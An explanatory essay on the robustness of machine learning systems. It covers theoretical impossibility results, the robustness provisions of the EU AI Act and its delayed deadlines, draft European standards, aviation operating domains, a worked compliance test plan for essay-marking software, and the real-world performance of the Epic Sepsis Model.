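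*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studied three assumptions that might make learning possible: the source and target inputs are similar, one model does well on both, and each input has the same correct answer in source and target. Researchers often rely on the last, called the covariate shift assumption, but it is not enough even when combined with one of the other two.

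For example, suppose a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, and a bright patch appears on half of them. The patch may appear in exactly the patients who have the disease, or in exactly those who don't. The new images have no labels, so the developer has the same data in both cases, and any given learning algorithm produces the same classifier. If its accuracy on the new images is $a$ in one case, it is $1-a$ in the other. The correct label for each image hasn't changed, and a single model could classify both the old and the new images correctly, but the developer can't tell which model that is.

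A popular remedy is to train a model so that source and target data look alike in its internal representation. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) contains a counterexample in which the representations match and the error on the source data is small, but the model still fails on the target. For example, training might match daytime stop signs with night-time speed limit signs. The two sets of data would then have matching representations, but the model would misread every sign at night.

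Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, they found that most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often much cheaper to collect.

These theorems rule out guarantees of success, but a model may still succeed. A spam filter may work well on personal mail, but its developer cannot know this without labels from that mail or good reasons to think the two mailboxes are alike. Grote, Genin and Sullivan write in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that research on robustness therefore proceeds largely by experiment, and that the context of use determines which changes a model should withstand. Legislators who require robustness must also decide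 what has to stay stable and under which changes.

### Invariant, responsive and adaptive systems

Stable performance does not always require stable behaviour. A car that drives at the same speed on dry roads and on snow behaves consistently but becomes less safe. Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a system can be robust:

- An invariant system does not react to the change. A car that drives in the same manner whatever the light, temperature or road conditions may keep its delivery times steady.
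- A responsive system adjusts to the conditions but learns nothing from them. The car slows down whenever snow or leaves cover the road, and does exactly the same the next time.
- An adaptive system changes itself. The car learns from experience how wind-driven dust affects its braking, and brakes earlier on the next dusty day.

One system can combine invariance, responsiveness and adaptation. Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues prefer invariance because it takes no time to work, but successful responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes.

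When labels reverse, an invariant classifier fails. A responsive one succeeds only if something in the input reveals the change, such as a border crossing in the car's location data. An adaptive one can recover after it receives correctly labelled examples, but until then a classifier that was 95% accurate is right 5% of the time. If the floor applies at every moment, this delay breaks the contract. A contract that allows a week for recovery would be easier to meet, but misreading stop signs for a week is hardly acceptable.

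Jensen and colleagues restrict their framework to changes that nobody designed to cause harm. When an attacker is present, adaptation adds a risk, because the attacker can poison what a system learns during use.

### Hornischer's no-go result

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) argues that some natural demands on trustworthy behaviour cannot all be met at once, except in trivial cases. He uses "behaviour" to mean something an observer can see the model do with an input, such as reading it as a stop sign. The model shows the behaviour robustly if it does the same with every relevantly similar input.

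If every "stop" label a model gives is robust, the model must label either all images as stop signs or none of them. This is because a series of pixel changes, each too small to matter, can turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign. If the model labels the first image "stop", robustness means it keeps that label after each change, so it ends up labeling the speed limit sign "stop" too. The argument assumes that the set of realistic images has no gaps. If the two kinds of sign form separate clusters with no realistic images in between, the argument fails, and a model can be robust on realistic images and still tell the signs apart.

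Hornischer's main theorem does not need a fixed measure of similarity or an unbroken chain of images. Write $\varphi$ for a behaviour and $\Box\varphi$ for showing it robustly. There are four premises:

- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour ($\Box\varphi \to \varphi$).
- Robustness: if a behaviour is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all ($\varphi \to \Box\varphi$).
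- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is robustly absent. A model that can be trusted to recognise the digit 7, for example, should robustly not see a 7 in a completely black image.
- Moore-closure: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy, so is $\varphi \lor \Box\neg\varphi$. This second behaviour means that the model either shows $\varphi$ already or cannot be tricked into it by a small change.

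The proof adapts a result about knowledge by the logician Frederic Fitch. Suppose that the "stop" reading $\varphi$ is trustworthy and that there is a borderline image, one the model does not read as a stop sign although it reads some similar image as one. The model can be tricked into saying "stop" on this image, so the behaviour "cannot be tricked" is absent there. That behaviour is trustworthy by Moore-closure, so by Countermodels there is an image on which it is robustly absent. On that image, the model robustly does not say "stop" and is robustly open to being tricked into saying it. By Factivity the model is open to the trick, so it reads some similar image as a stop sign. But it robustly does not say "stop", so it reads no similar image that way. This contradiction rules out borderline images. With the Robustness premise, their absence implies that if the model reads one image as a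 stop sign, it reads all similar images that way too.

Giving up Factivity does not avoid the proof's conclusion, because the proof also works with a weaker premise. Rejecting that premise too would mean accepting that a model can be robustly vulnerable to a trick on an image where no small change would trick it. We could then infer very little from robustness about the particular image the model is given.

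Without the Robustness premise, a reading can be trustworthy even though a sticker would change it. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong. He describes a COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative training images came from different datasets. The detector learned to use the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the datasets. Even when such a detector is right, it is right partly by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

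Of the options, Hornischer explores giving up Countermodels in most detail. Each input gets its own safe distance instead of one fixed distance for all inputs, and this distance can shrink towards zero near the boundary between two answers. Borderline images then exist, but they form a line with no width, so the model is not robustly open to being tricked on any image. The drawback is that robustness becomes too easy to achieve. A typical neural network that outputs "stop" when its estimated probability exceeds 0.9 counts as robust however badly its developers trained it. A safe distance may also be too small for a computer to represent, which makes it useless in practice.

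Hornischer mentions a stricter version of this approach that keeps Countermodels and loses Moore-closure. We could then trust the model when it outputs "stop" without trusting its other outputs to resist attacks. This may be tolerable if only one kind of error is dangerous. An attacker could make the car brake for no reason but not ignore a stop sign it had recognised.

His third option uses probability and counts a behaviour as robust if it occurs on most nearby inputs, for instance with a probability above 0.7. This also gives up strict Factivity, and in his worked example Countermodels fails too. He considers it a promising middle way that needs more work. One problem is that two behaviours can each pass the 0.7 threshold, with a probability of 0.8, while both occur together with a probability of only 0.6. A worse problem for security is that an attacker will look for a small change that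 alters the reading, even if 99% of small changes leave it intact.

The theorem is less of a problem for a contract that requires robustness on only a stated share of inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model says "stop" above 0.5, and two inputs count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. The model's answer is not robust between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is robust on the other 80% of inputs, so the model can meet a contract that requires robust answers on 75% of them. Such a contract gives up the Robustness premise for the remaining 25%. This is reasonable near the boundary, because the correct answer has to change somewhere between a stop sign and a speed limit sign, and a model that never changed its answer would be wrong about at least one of them.

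### Requirements that conflict with each other

Hornischer's premises all concern one kind of stability, but a trustworthy system usually needs several. Binkyte and colleagues express robustness, fairness and privacy as demands for stability, which they call invariances. They argue that trade-offs arise when these demands conflict with each other or with accuracy. For example, a feature may improve predictions at one hospital but be misleading at the next, or it may help everywhere but act as a proxy for the patient's age.

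Binkyte and colleagues propose causal knowledge as a remedy. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables affect which others, and it lets developers block some influences on a prediction and keep the rest. In their example, a model uses 6,000 artificial patient records from three simulated hospitals to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days. Age affects readmission through a laboratory result, which they treat as a legitimate influence, and through insurance type, which they treat as unfair. Age also has a small direct effect, which they disallow. Each hospital's equipment leaves a different artefact in the data, but these artefacts don't affect readmission. To test robustness, they kept one hospital out of the training data. Its artefact averaged 3.0, compared with 0 and 1.5 at the other two.

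| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory result, insurance and artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to every feature | Much less accurate, and still leaks information about insurance |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and discourages different average predictions for the two age groups | Fairer, but less accurate and more dependent on the artefact |
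| Partial causal knowledge | Varies insurance artificially and trains on additional simulated hospitals | Most robust at the unfamiliar hospital |
| Full causal graph | Uses only the laboratory result and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

One demand can work against another. The fairness penalty suppressed the legitimate influence of age along with the unfair one, and the model then relied more on the artefact, which a robust model should ignore.

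The success of the causal methods is weaker evidence than it looks, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They ran a single simulation with one set of numbers and gave the causal model the true causal graph. The causal model was guaranteed a perfect explainability score, because the score measured how far predictions depended on approved features and the model had no others. Fairness and privacy depended on insurance, so removing that variable improved both. The causal model was also the only one to receive the hospital's identity directly, which may account for part of its lead in accuracy. The method that scored best on robustness trained on six hospitals, while the others trained on two.

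Outside a simulation, developers have to learn or guess the graph, and a mistake in it can lead a model to omit an important factor or depend on an unstable one. Methods that use no explicit graph rely on varied training data, and they can fail if every hospital in the data shares the same misleading pattern. Even a correct graph does not determine which influences are fair. In the simulation, insurance type affects readmission, so a model that excludes it loses useful information about who is likely to return. Binkyte and colleagues accept that people may disagree about such choices and that some conflicts, such as between strong privacy and usefulness, may have no complete solution.

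## The European AI Act and the standards meant to test it

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, legally requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to perform stably. These include AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys (Annex I), and AI used in sensitive fields such as education, recruitment and law enforcement (Annex III). Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

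### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This resembles the common definition in the first section, with a level of performance and a period over which it must hold, but it uses the word "appropriate" instead of a number. It is also unclear how much performance can decline and still count as consistent. If everyone agrees that 90% accuracy is appropriate, a system that slips from 95% to 91% over three years has stayed above that level throughout, but a deployer could reasonably complain that its performance was not consistent.

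Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This comes close to a contract in Jacovi and Miller's sense, since a buyer can compare the declared figure with how the system performs. Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, but Article 13, which governs the instructions, extends the duty to robustness and cybersecurity.

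Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. This doesn't tell providers when they have done enough, because they can nearly always add another safeguard. The paragraph suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Redundancy helps when a camera breaks and a second one can take over, but running a second copy of the same model doesn't protect against distribution shift, because both copies make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input.

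The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. For example, a recruitment system might shortlist few applicants from one college. The employer then hires few of them, so the next batch of training data contains few successful employees from that college, and the system ranks the college's applicants even lower. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. It is less clear whether the wording covers a model that stays fixed between yearly retrainings, which can produce the same loop more slowly.

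Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". It doesn't specify a threat model, so a provider could test against an attacker who knows nothing about the system or one who has a full copy of it. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to accidents, whereas paragraph 5 only requires protection against attackers that is appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both paragraphs.

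### Testing before sale and monitoring afterwards

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a risk management process throughout a system's life. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, and reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't name who judges this, but the provider must run the process.

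Article 9 also requires providers to test each system before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the thresholds before testing prevents a provider from looking at the results and then choosing a threshold that the system happens to pass. The article gives no values for these thresholds.

*Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. According to *Recital 155*, this lets providers correct problems promptly. Providers often depend on deployers for the data, and the duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities. A police force may therefore be the only party able to tell that a system it uses has become less accurate.

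Together, these articles require providers to reassess risks using data from the system's use, so testing once before launch is not enough. This makes the Act stronger on change over time than many of the academic definitions. A provider whose system breaches the Act may be fined, and authorities can restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market.

### The new dates

As of October 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties shortly before the first of them would have applied. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's overview, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

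| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as education and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus cites late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also replaces a planned compulsory monitoring template with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

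Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This rule suits conventional machinery, such as lifts, better than machine learning, because a model can lose accuracy when the world changes even if its design stays the same. A recruitment system from 2027 could drift far from its original performance without ever coming under Article 15. If retraining counts as a significant change, the provider also has a reason not to retrain the old model.

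The Omnibus treats a high-risk system as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission can also limit other requirements for Annex I products where a product law gives equivalent protection.

### Performance under "any circumstances"

Providers who want a more exact meaning of robustness can turn to official definitions, which differ in small but important ways. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on assessing neural networks, counts an AI system as robust if it maintains its level of performance under any circumstances. European standards bodies have adopted this report. Jensen and colleagues quote a later international document on the vocabulary of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC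 TS 5723, as using "a variety of circumstances" instead.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, adopts the wording of ISO/IEC TS 5723. It adds that a system should limit harm to people when operating in unexpected settings. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes "robust and secure AI" as systems that reliably perform at expected levels despite uncertainty and threats.

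| Definition | What the system must keep up | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Its level of performance | Any circumstances |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Its level of performance | A variety of circumstances |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Its level of performance, while limiting harm in unexpected settings | A variety of circumstances |
| Software Engineering Institute | Expected levels of performance | Uncertainty, danger and threat |
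| Article 15 of the AI Act | An appropriate level, consistently | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and attacks, throughout the lifecycle |

"Its level of performance" refers to the system's own baseline, so a system that guesses by coin toss meets the first two definitions, as it met the bare formula in the previous section. "Expected levels" and "an appropriate level" imply a standard outside the system, which sets a minimum only once someone quantifies it. Only the Software Engineering Institute and Article 15 explicitly mention hostile conditions.

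No test can establish performance under "any circumstances", because tests cover a finite number of conditions and the phrase has no limit. Covering even a short list of conditions can take millions of tests. Suppose a road-sign classifier has to cope with five levels each of light, rain, fog, dirt, distance and viewing angle, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Testing each combination with 300 photographs would take about 4.7 million photographs. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on the 300 photographs for one combination, its error rate there could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. The tests would also leave out conditions not on the list, such as a sticker on the sign, a broken lens or a new sign design.

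Putting tape over a camera is enough to disprove the claim that a system maintains its performance under any circumstances. Since every system fails under some circumstances, the word "any" cannot separate good systems from bad ones. Engineers probably read it as any circumstances within the intended use, but then somebody has to specify those circumstances. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes statistical methods that check whether performance drops by only a limited amount compared with undisturbed data. Passing such a test shows that a system tolerates the chosen changes, which is much less than the definition requires.

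The phrase "a variety of circumstances" has the opposite weakness. Providers can really test against it, but the test need not be demanding. A provider could test only in sunshine and light cloud and truthfully report having tested in a variety of circumstances.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues also call the Act's robustness provisions vague, because they set general objectives "without providing parameters, metrics, or acceptability thresholds". Providers then have to interpret the provisions themselves, and may do so arbitrarily or comply only superficially. The criticism is correct in that the Act sets no values, though Article 9 does require providers to choose metrics and thresholds before testing.

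To make the requirement usable, Tamponi and colleagues ask two questions, which simplify Freiesleben and Grote's four elements. One of them, "Robustness of what?", concerns which part of the system's performance has to stay stable. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, precision is the share of selected videos that are safe, and recall is the share of all safe videos that the filter selects. Precision matters more here, because a parent will accept losing some harmless cartoons. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may prefer high recall and accept some false alarms. If a change in lighting lowers its system's recall but not its precision, the shop will miss more thieves, and a single accuracy figure could hide this.

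Tamponi and colleagues say that the changes a system has to withstand ("robustness to what?") depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. Images may be blurred or taken in bad weather, for example, while text may contain typing errors or unusual phrasing.

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different evaluations. They illustrate this with two published studies of medical images that used the same broad type of neural network and the same main measure. In one, researchers studying kidney cancer in tissue samples tried six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers looking for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays trained a model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

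The comparison shows that similar tasks can receive very different tests, but not that the difference is justified. Somebody could tamper with an X-ray as well as with a tissue image. The kidney researchers also trained and tested on data from different sources, so shift was relevant to their model too. The tests may differ as much because of what each team wanted to study as because of what each hospital would need. This strengthens the worry about arbitrary choices, because a provider could cite either study as a precedent for testing only one of the two problems.

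They propose general standards that would set the principles and terms for all AI systems. Standards for each field, such as healthcare or education, would list the changes that matter there, along with their causes and possible remedies. European standards organisations would also keep an online repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, to which providers could add new methods and lessons. The repository would also point to suitable regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise trials under realistic conditions.

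This would make providers less likely to omit an obvious change by accident. It would do less about the level of performance, because Tamponi and colleagues still let providers choose among technical options. Providers also benefit from recommending tests that their own products pass, so the organisations would need staff who can judge whether those tests are good. Writing standards for a dozen fields would also take time, and even the general standards are late.

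### The case for leaving numbers to standards

Legislators had good reasons not to write a figure into Article 15. No single accuracy level suits both a system that marks school essays and one that controls a lift. Even within one field, the best measure depends on which errors do the most harm. A number in the Act would also be slow to change. Just changing the dates when the high-risk rules apply took a proposal from the Commission and votes in the Parliament and the Council. A standards committee, by contrast, can revise a test method without amending the Act.

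The EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards. At the Commission's request, technical committees write a European standard, which becomes harmonised if the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the *Official Journal*. A provider who follows it receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can also take a different approach if they can show that it meets the law. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* adds that standards should create equal conditions of competition, particularly for small companies. Knowing which tests will satisfy the authorities helps a start-up without a legal department a great deal.

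This argument works only if the standards contain what the law leaves out. Tamponi and colleagues describe conflicting expectations. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. The Commission's formal request calls for concrete specifications that testers can verify, with at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which is adopting the future standard on accuracy and robustness, describes its contents as "high-level horizontal requirements", where "horizontal" means applying across all sectors. If the final text stays at that level, neither the Act nor the standard will set a minimum, and each provider will have to choose its own.

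Anyone can read the AI Act free of charge, but copyright restricts access to many standards. A job applicant who wants to know what requirements a recruitment system had to meet may find the legal duty in the Act but have to pay for the standard that describes the test.

### Where the European standards stand

The committee in charge belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. It missed its original deadline of 30 April 2025, and the associations then adopted an exceptional shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, and then a second, formal vote. Under the shortcut, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee keeps the comments for the next version. This saves time,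 but a provider may have to follow a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Of the standards that matter most here, the one on quality management is the furthest along. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as published, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that predates the standard's publication date of 4 August 2026, lists it as not harmonised. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity reached the enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. DIN, the German standards institute, still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft in *AI trustworthiness framework*. In the table, "pr" marks a draft.

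| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, at enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |

The quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it and still not know how accurate its system has to be. The drafts closest to Article 15 are still missing. If they appear in early 2027, the Commission will have to decide whether to cite them, and providers of Annex III systems will have less than a year to run the tests before December.

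### Declared operating conditions in aviation

Aviation regulators start by asking where and when a system will work. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on 10 November 2025 on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, most of the Act's articles do not apply to aircraft, but officials must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

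In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions in which the whole system will operate. Developers then define a narrower technical version, the operational design domain, for the part that contains the machine learning model. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, and control over which version of the system is in use.

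Imagine a camera system that helps pilots find the runway. Its developers might declare these conditions:

- daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres
- a distance of between 300 metres and 4 kilometres from the runway
- a paved runway with standard markings
- an approach angle of between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees

Testers can now divide each range into parts and check that they have enough images from every combination. They can also test most heavily near the edges, for example at exactly 5 kilometres of visibility in haze. If visibility drops to 3 kilometres, the system has left its domain and should alert the pilots instead of producing an unreliable output. The list serves as the set of admissible changes $C$, and it replaces "any circumstances" with conditions that people can measure from the cockpit.

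Developers could make the tests easy by declaring a very small domain, but the product would be harder to sell because an airline can see that it is useless at night. Conditions that nobody thought to list are a greater danger. Dirt on the lens is not among the four conditions above, so the system could be inside its declared domain and still be unable to see. An attacker could also paint false markings on a taxiway in bright sunshine without taking the system outside that domain. A domain therefore needs a threat model, and also a minimum level of performance, because it specifies only where the system must work, not how well.

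Defining a domain is also difficult in practice. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for a neural network. Developers also have to show how each requirement traces back to those assumptions.

 Developers also have to show how each requirement traces back to those assumptions.

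The 2025 proposal is only a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. This sequence of general rules followed by rules for each field resembles the layers that Tamponi and colleagues recommend.

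### From Article 15 to a test plan

Suppose a company sells software that marks entrance-exam essays for technical colleges as pass or fail. This is a high-risk use under Annex III, because the marks determine who gets a place. Each year 40,000 candidates sit the exam, and experienced examiners would pass 30,000 of them. The table shows how the company could turn the Act's wording into a test plan. Every entry in the last column is an invented example of a decision that the law leaves to the provider.

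| Requirement in the Act | What the provider has to choose | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | A measure and a floor | Agreement with a panel of three examiners on at least 90% of essays |
| Probabilistic thresholds | How certain the result must be | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above the floor |
| Acceptable remaining risk | Which errors matter most | The software fails at most 5% of candidates who deserve to pass |
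| Resilience to errors and faults | Which changes to test | New essay topics, and scans with up to 3% of words misread |
| Feedback loops | What the model learns from | Human examiners' marks only |
| Resilience to attacks | A threat model | Candidates can insert 50 memorised words but cannot see the model |
| Consistent performance | How often to check, and for how long | After each yearly exam, for five years |
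| Post-market monitoring | Which data to collect, and how to respond | Examiners re-mark 1,000 random essays and take over if accuracy is below the floor |

The accuracy floor allows 4,000 wrong results a year. The limit on undeserved failures allows up to 1,500 of these to go to candidates who should have passed. The other 2,500 could be passes for candidates who should have failed, a quarter of all who should have failed. A college that worries about unprepared students might find those 2,500 passes unacceptable, while a candidates' association might object more strongly to the 1,500 undeserved failures.

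How certain the result must be also affects whether a system passes. If the lower end of the confidence interval has to meet the required score, a system that scores 92% passes on 1,000 test essays, where the interval starts at about 90.3%, but fails on 400, where it starts at about 89.3%.

Suppose that accuracy is 92% on new topics and 92% on poor scans, but 86% for candidates writing in their second language. The software passes the company's plan because the plan doesn't test those candidates separately. An authority could argue strongly against this omission, since Article 9 requires providers to look for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. It could also object if the company had left out attacks, because Article 15 mentions adversarial examples. A lawyer might dispute whether a candidate who games the software is an "unauthorised third party", since candidates are entitled to submit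 essays, but ignoring the problem would be hard to defend. The authority would find it much harder to show that the floor should have been 93% instead of 90%, because neither article provides a benchmark.

The plan also doesn't need an outside body's approval before the software goes on sale. According to the European Parliament and Council, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor under Annex III. The essay company therefore assesses its own compliance, and an authority may not look at its choices until thousands of candidates have received their results.

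The company also has to choose the period over which it measures accuracy. In the third year, the colleges start to reward short, practical answers, and accuracy falls to 88%. The five yearly figures are 94%, 93%, 88%, 92% and 93%, which average 92%. Under the company's plan, the third year is a breach, and human examiners take over the marking. If the company had instead promised an average of 90% over five years, it would have kept its promise and could have argued that its performance was consistent, even though the third year's candidates would have received about 4,800 wrong results.

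## A hospital sepsis alert after deployment

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Hospitals therefore want software that warns staff before the condition becomes obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a program called the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. Those hospitals assume the developer's test results will hold for them too.

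### From patient record to alert

The original model is a logistic regression that assigns a fixed weight to each item in a patient's record and combines the weighted items into a risk score from 0 to 100. The items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, the software recalculated each patient's score every 20 minutes. It alerted staff when a score was 6 or higher, and they had to decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. A hospital committee had chosen this threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

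The clinical objective is to warn staff about septic patients early enough to change their care. A model can give septic patients higher scores than other patients and still fail to do this, for example if the scores rise only after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics.

### The evaluation at Michigan Medicine

Researchers at the university published the first independent test of the model in 2021. They examined about 38,500 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them (7%) involved sepsis. They defined sepsis using the criteria of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), such as abnormal vital signs together with signs of organ failure.

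They measured discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients by risk, with a figure called the AUC. If we pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the AUC is the probability that the first has the higher score. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results:

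| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC at Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| AUC in Epic's own documents | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases that set off an alert) | 33% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% |
| Share of all hospitalisations with an alert | 18% |

The model flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations, of which about 840 involved sepsis. It missed about 1,700 other sepsis cases. Many of the 840 correct alerts gave staff no new information, because a clinician had already noticed the problem. By the researchers' count, only 7% of all sepsis cases were flagged by the model after clinicians had missed them.

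### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

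183 is 7% of 2,552, so Epic and the researchers appear to be describing the same patients. Epic sees them as people who might have received earlier treatment, but the hospital would have had to handle alerts on about 38 hospitalisations for each of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and what else the staff could be doing, and nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand.

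The argument about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of sepsis cases and would then miss more. The AUC would not change, because it measures how the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals bill differently, and a model trained on clinicians' interventions learns to predict cases that clinicians have already recognised.

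An evaluation elsewhere, cited by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, supports this explanation. It used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range. A contract that guarantees an AUC of 0.8 for "sepsis" is therefore incomplete unless it states which patients count as septic and from what moment.

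### COVID-19 changes the patients

In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan Medicine switched off the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. The chair of the hospital's AI committee co-wrote a letter about the decision, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). It explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. More patients arrived with a fever, which is a covariate shift, and a fever was more likely than before to come from a virus, which is a concept shift.

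Other hospitals saw the same increase in alerts. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a comparison across four health systems. According to EHRIntelligence, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

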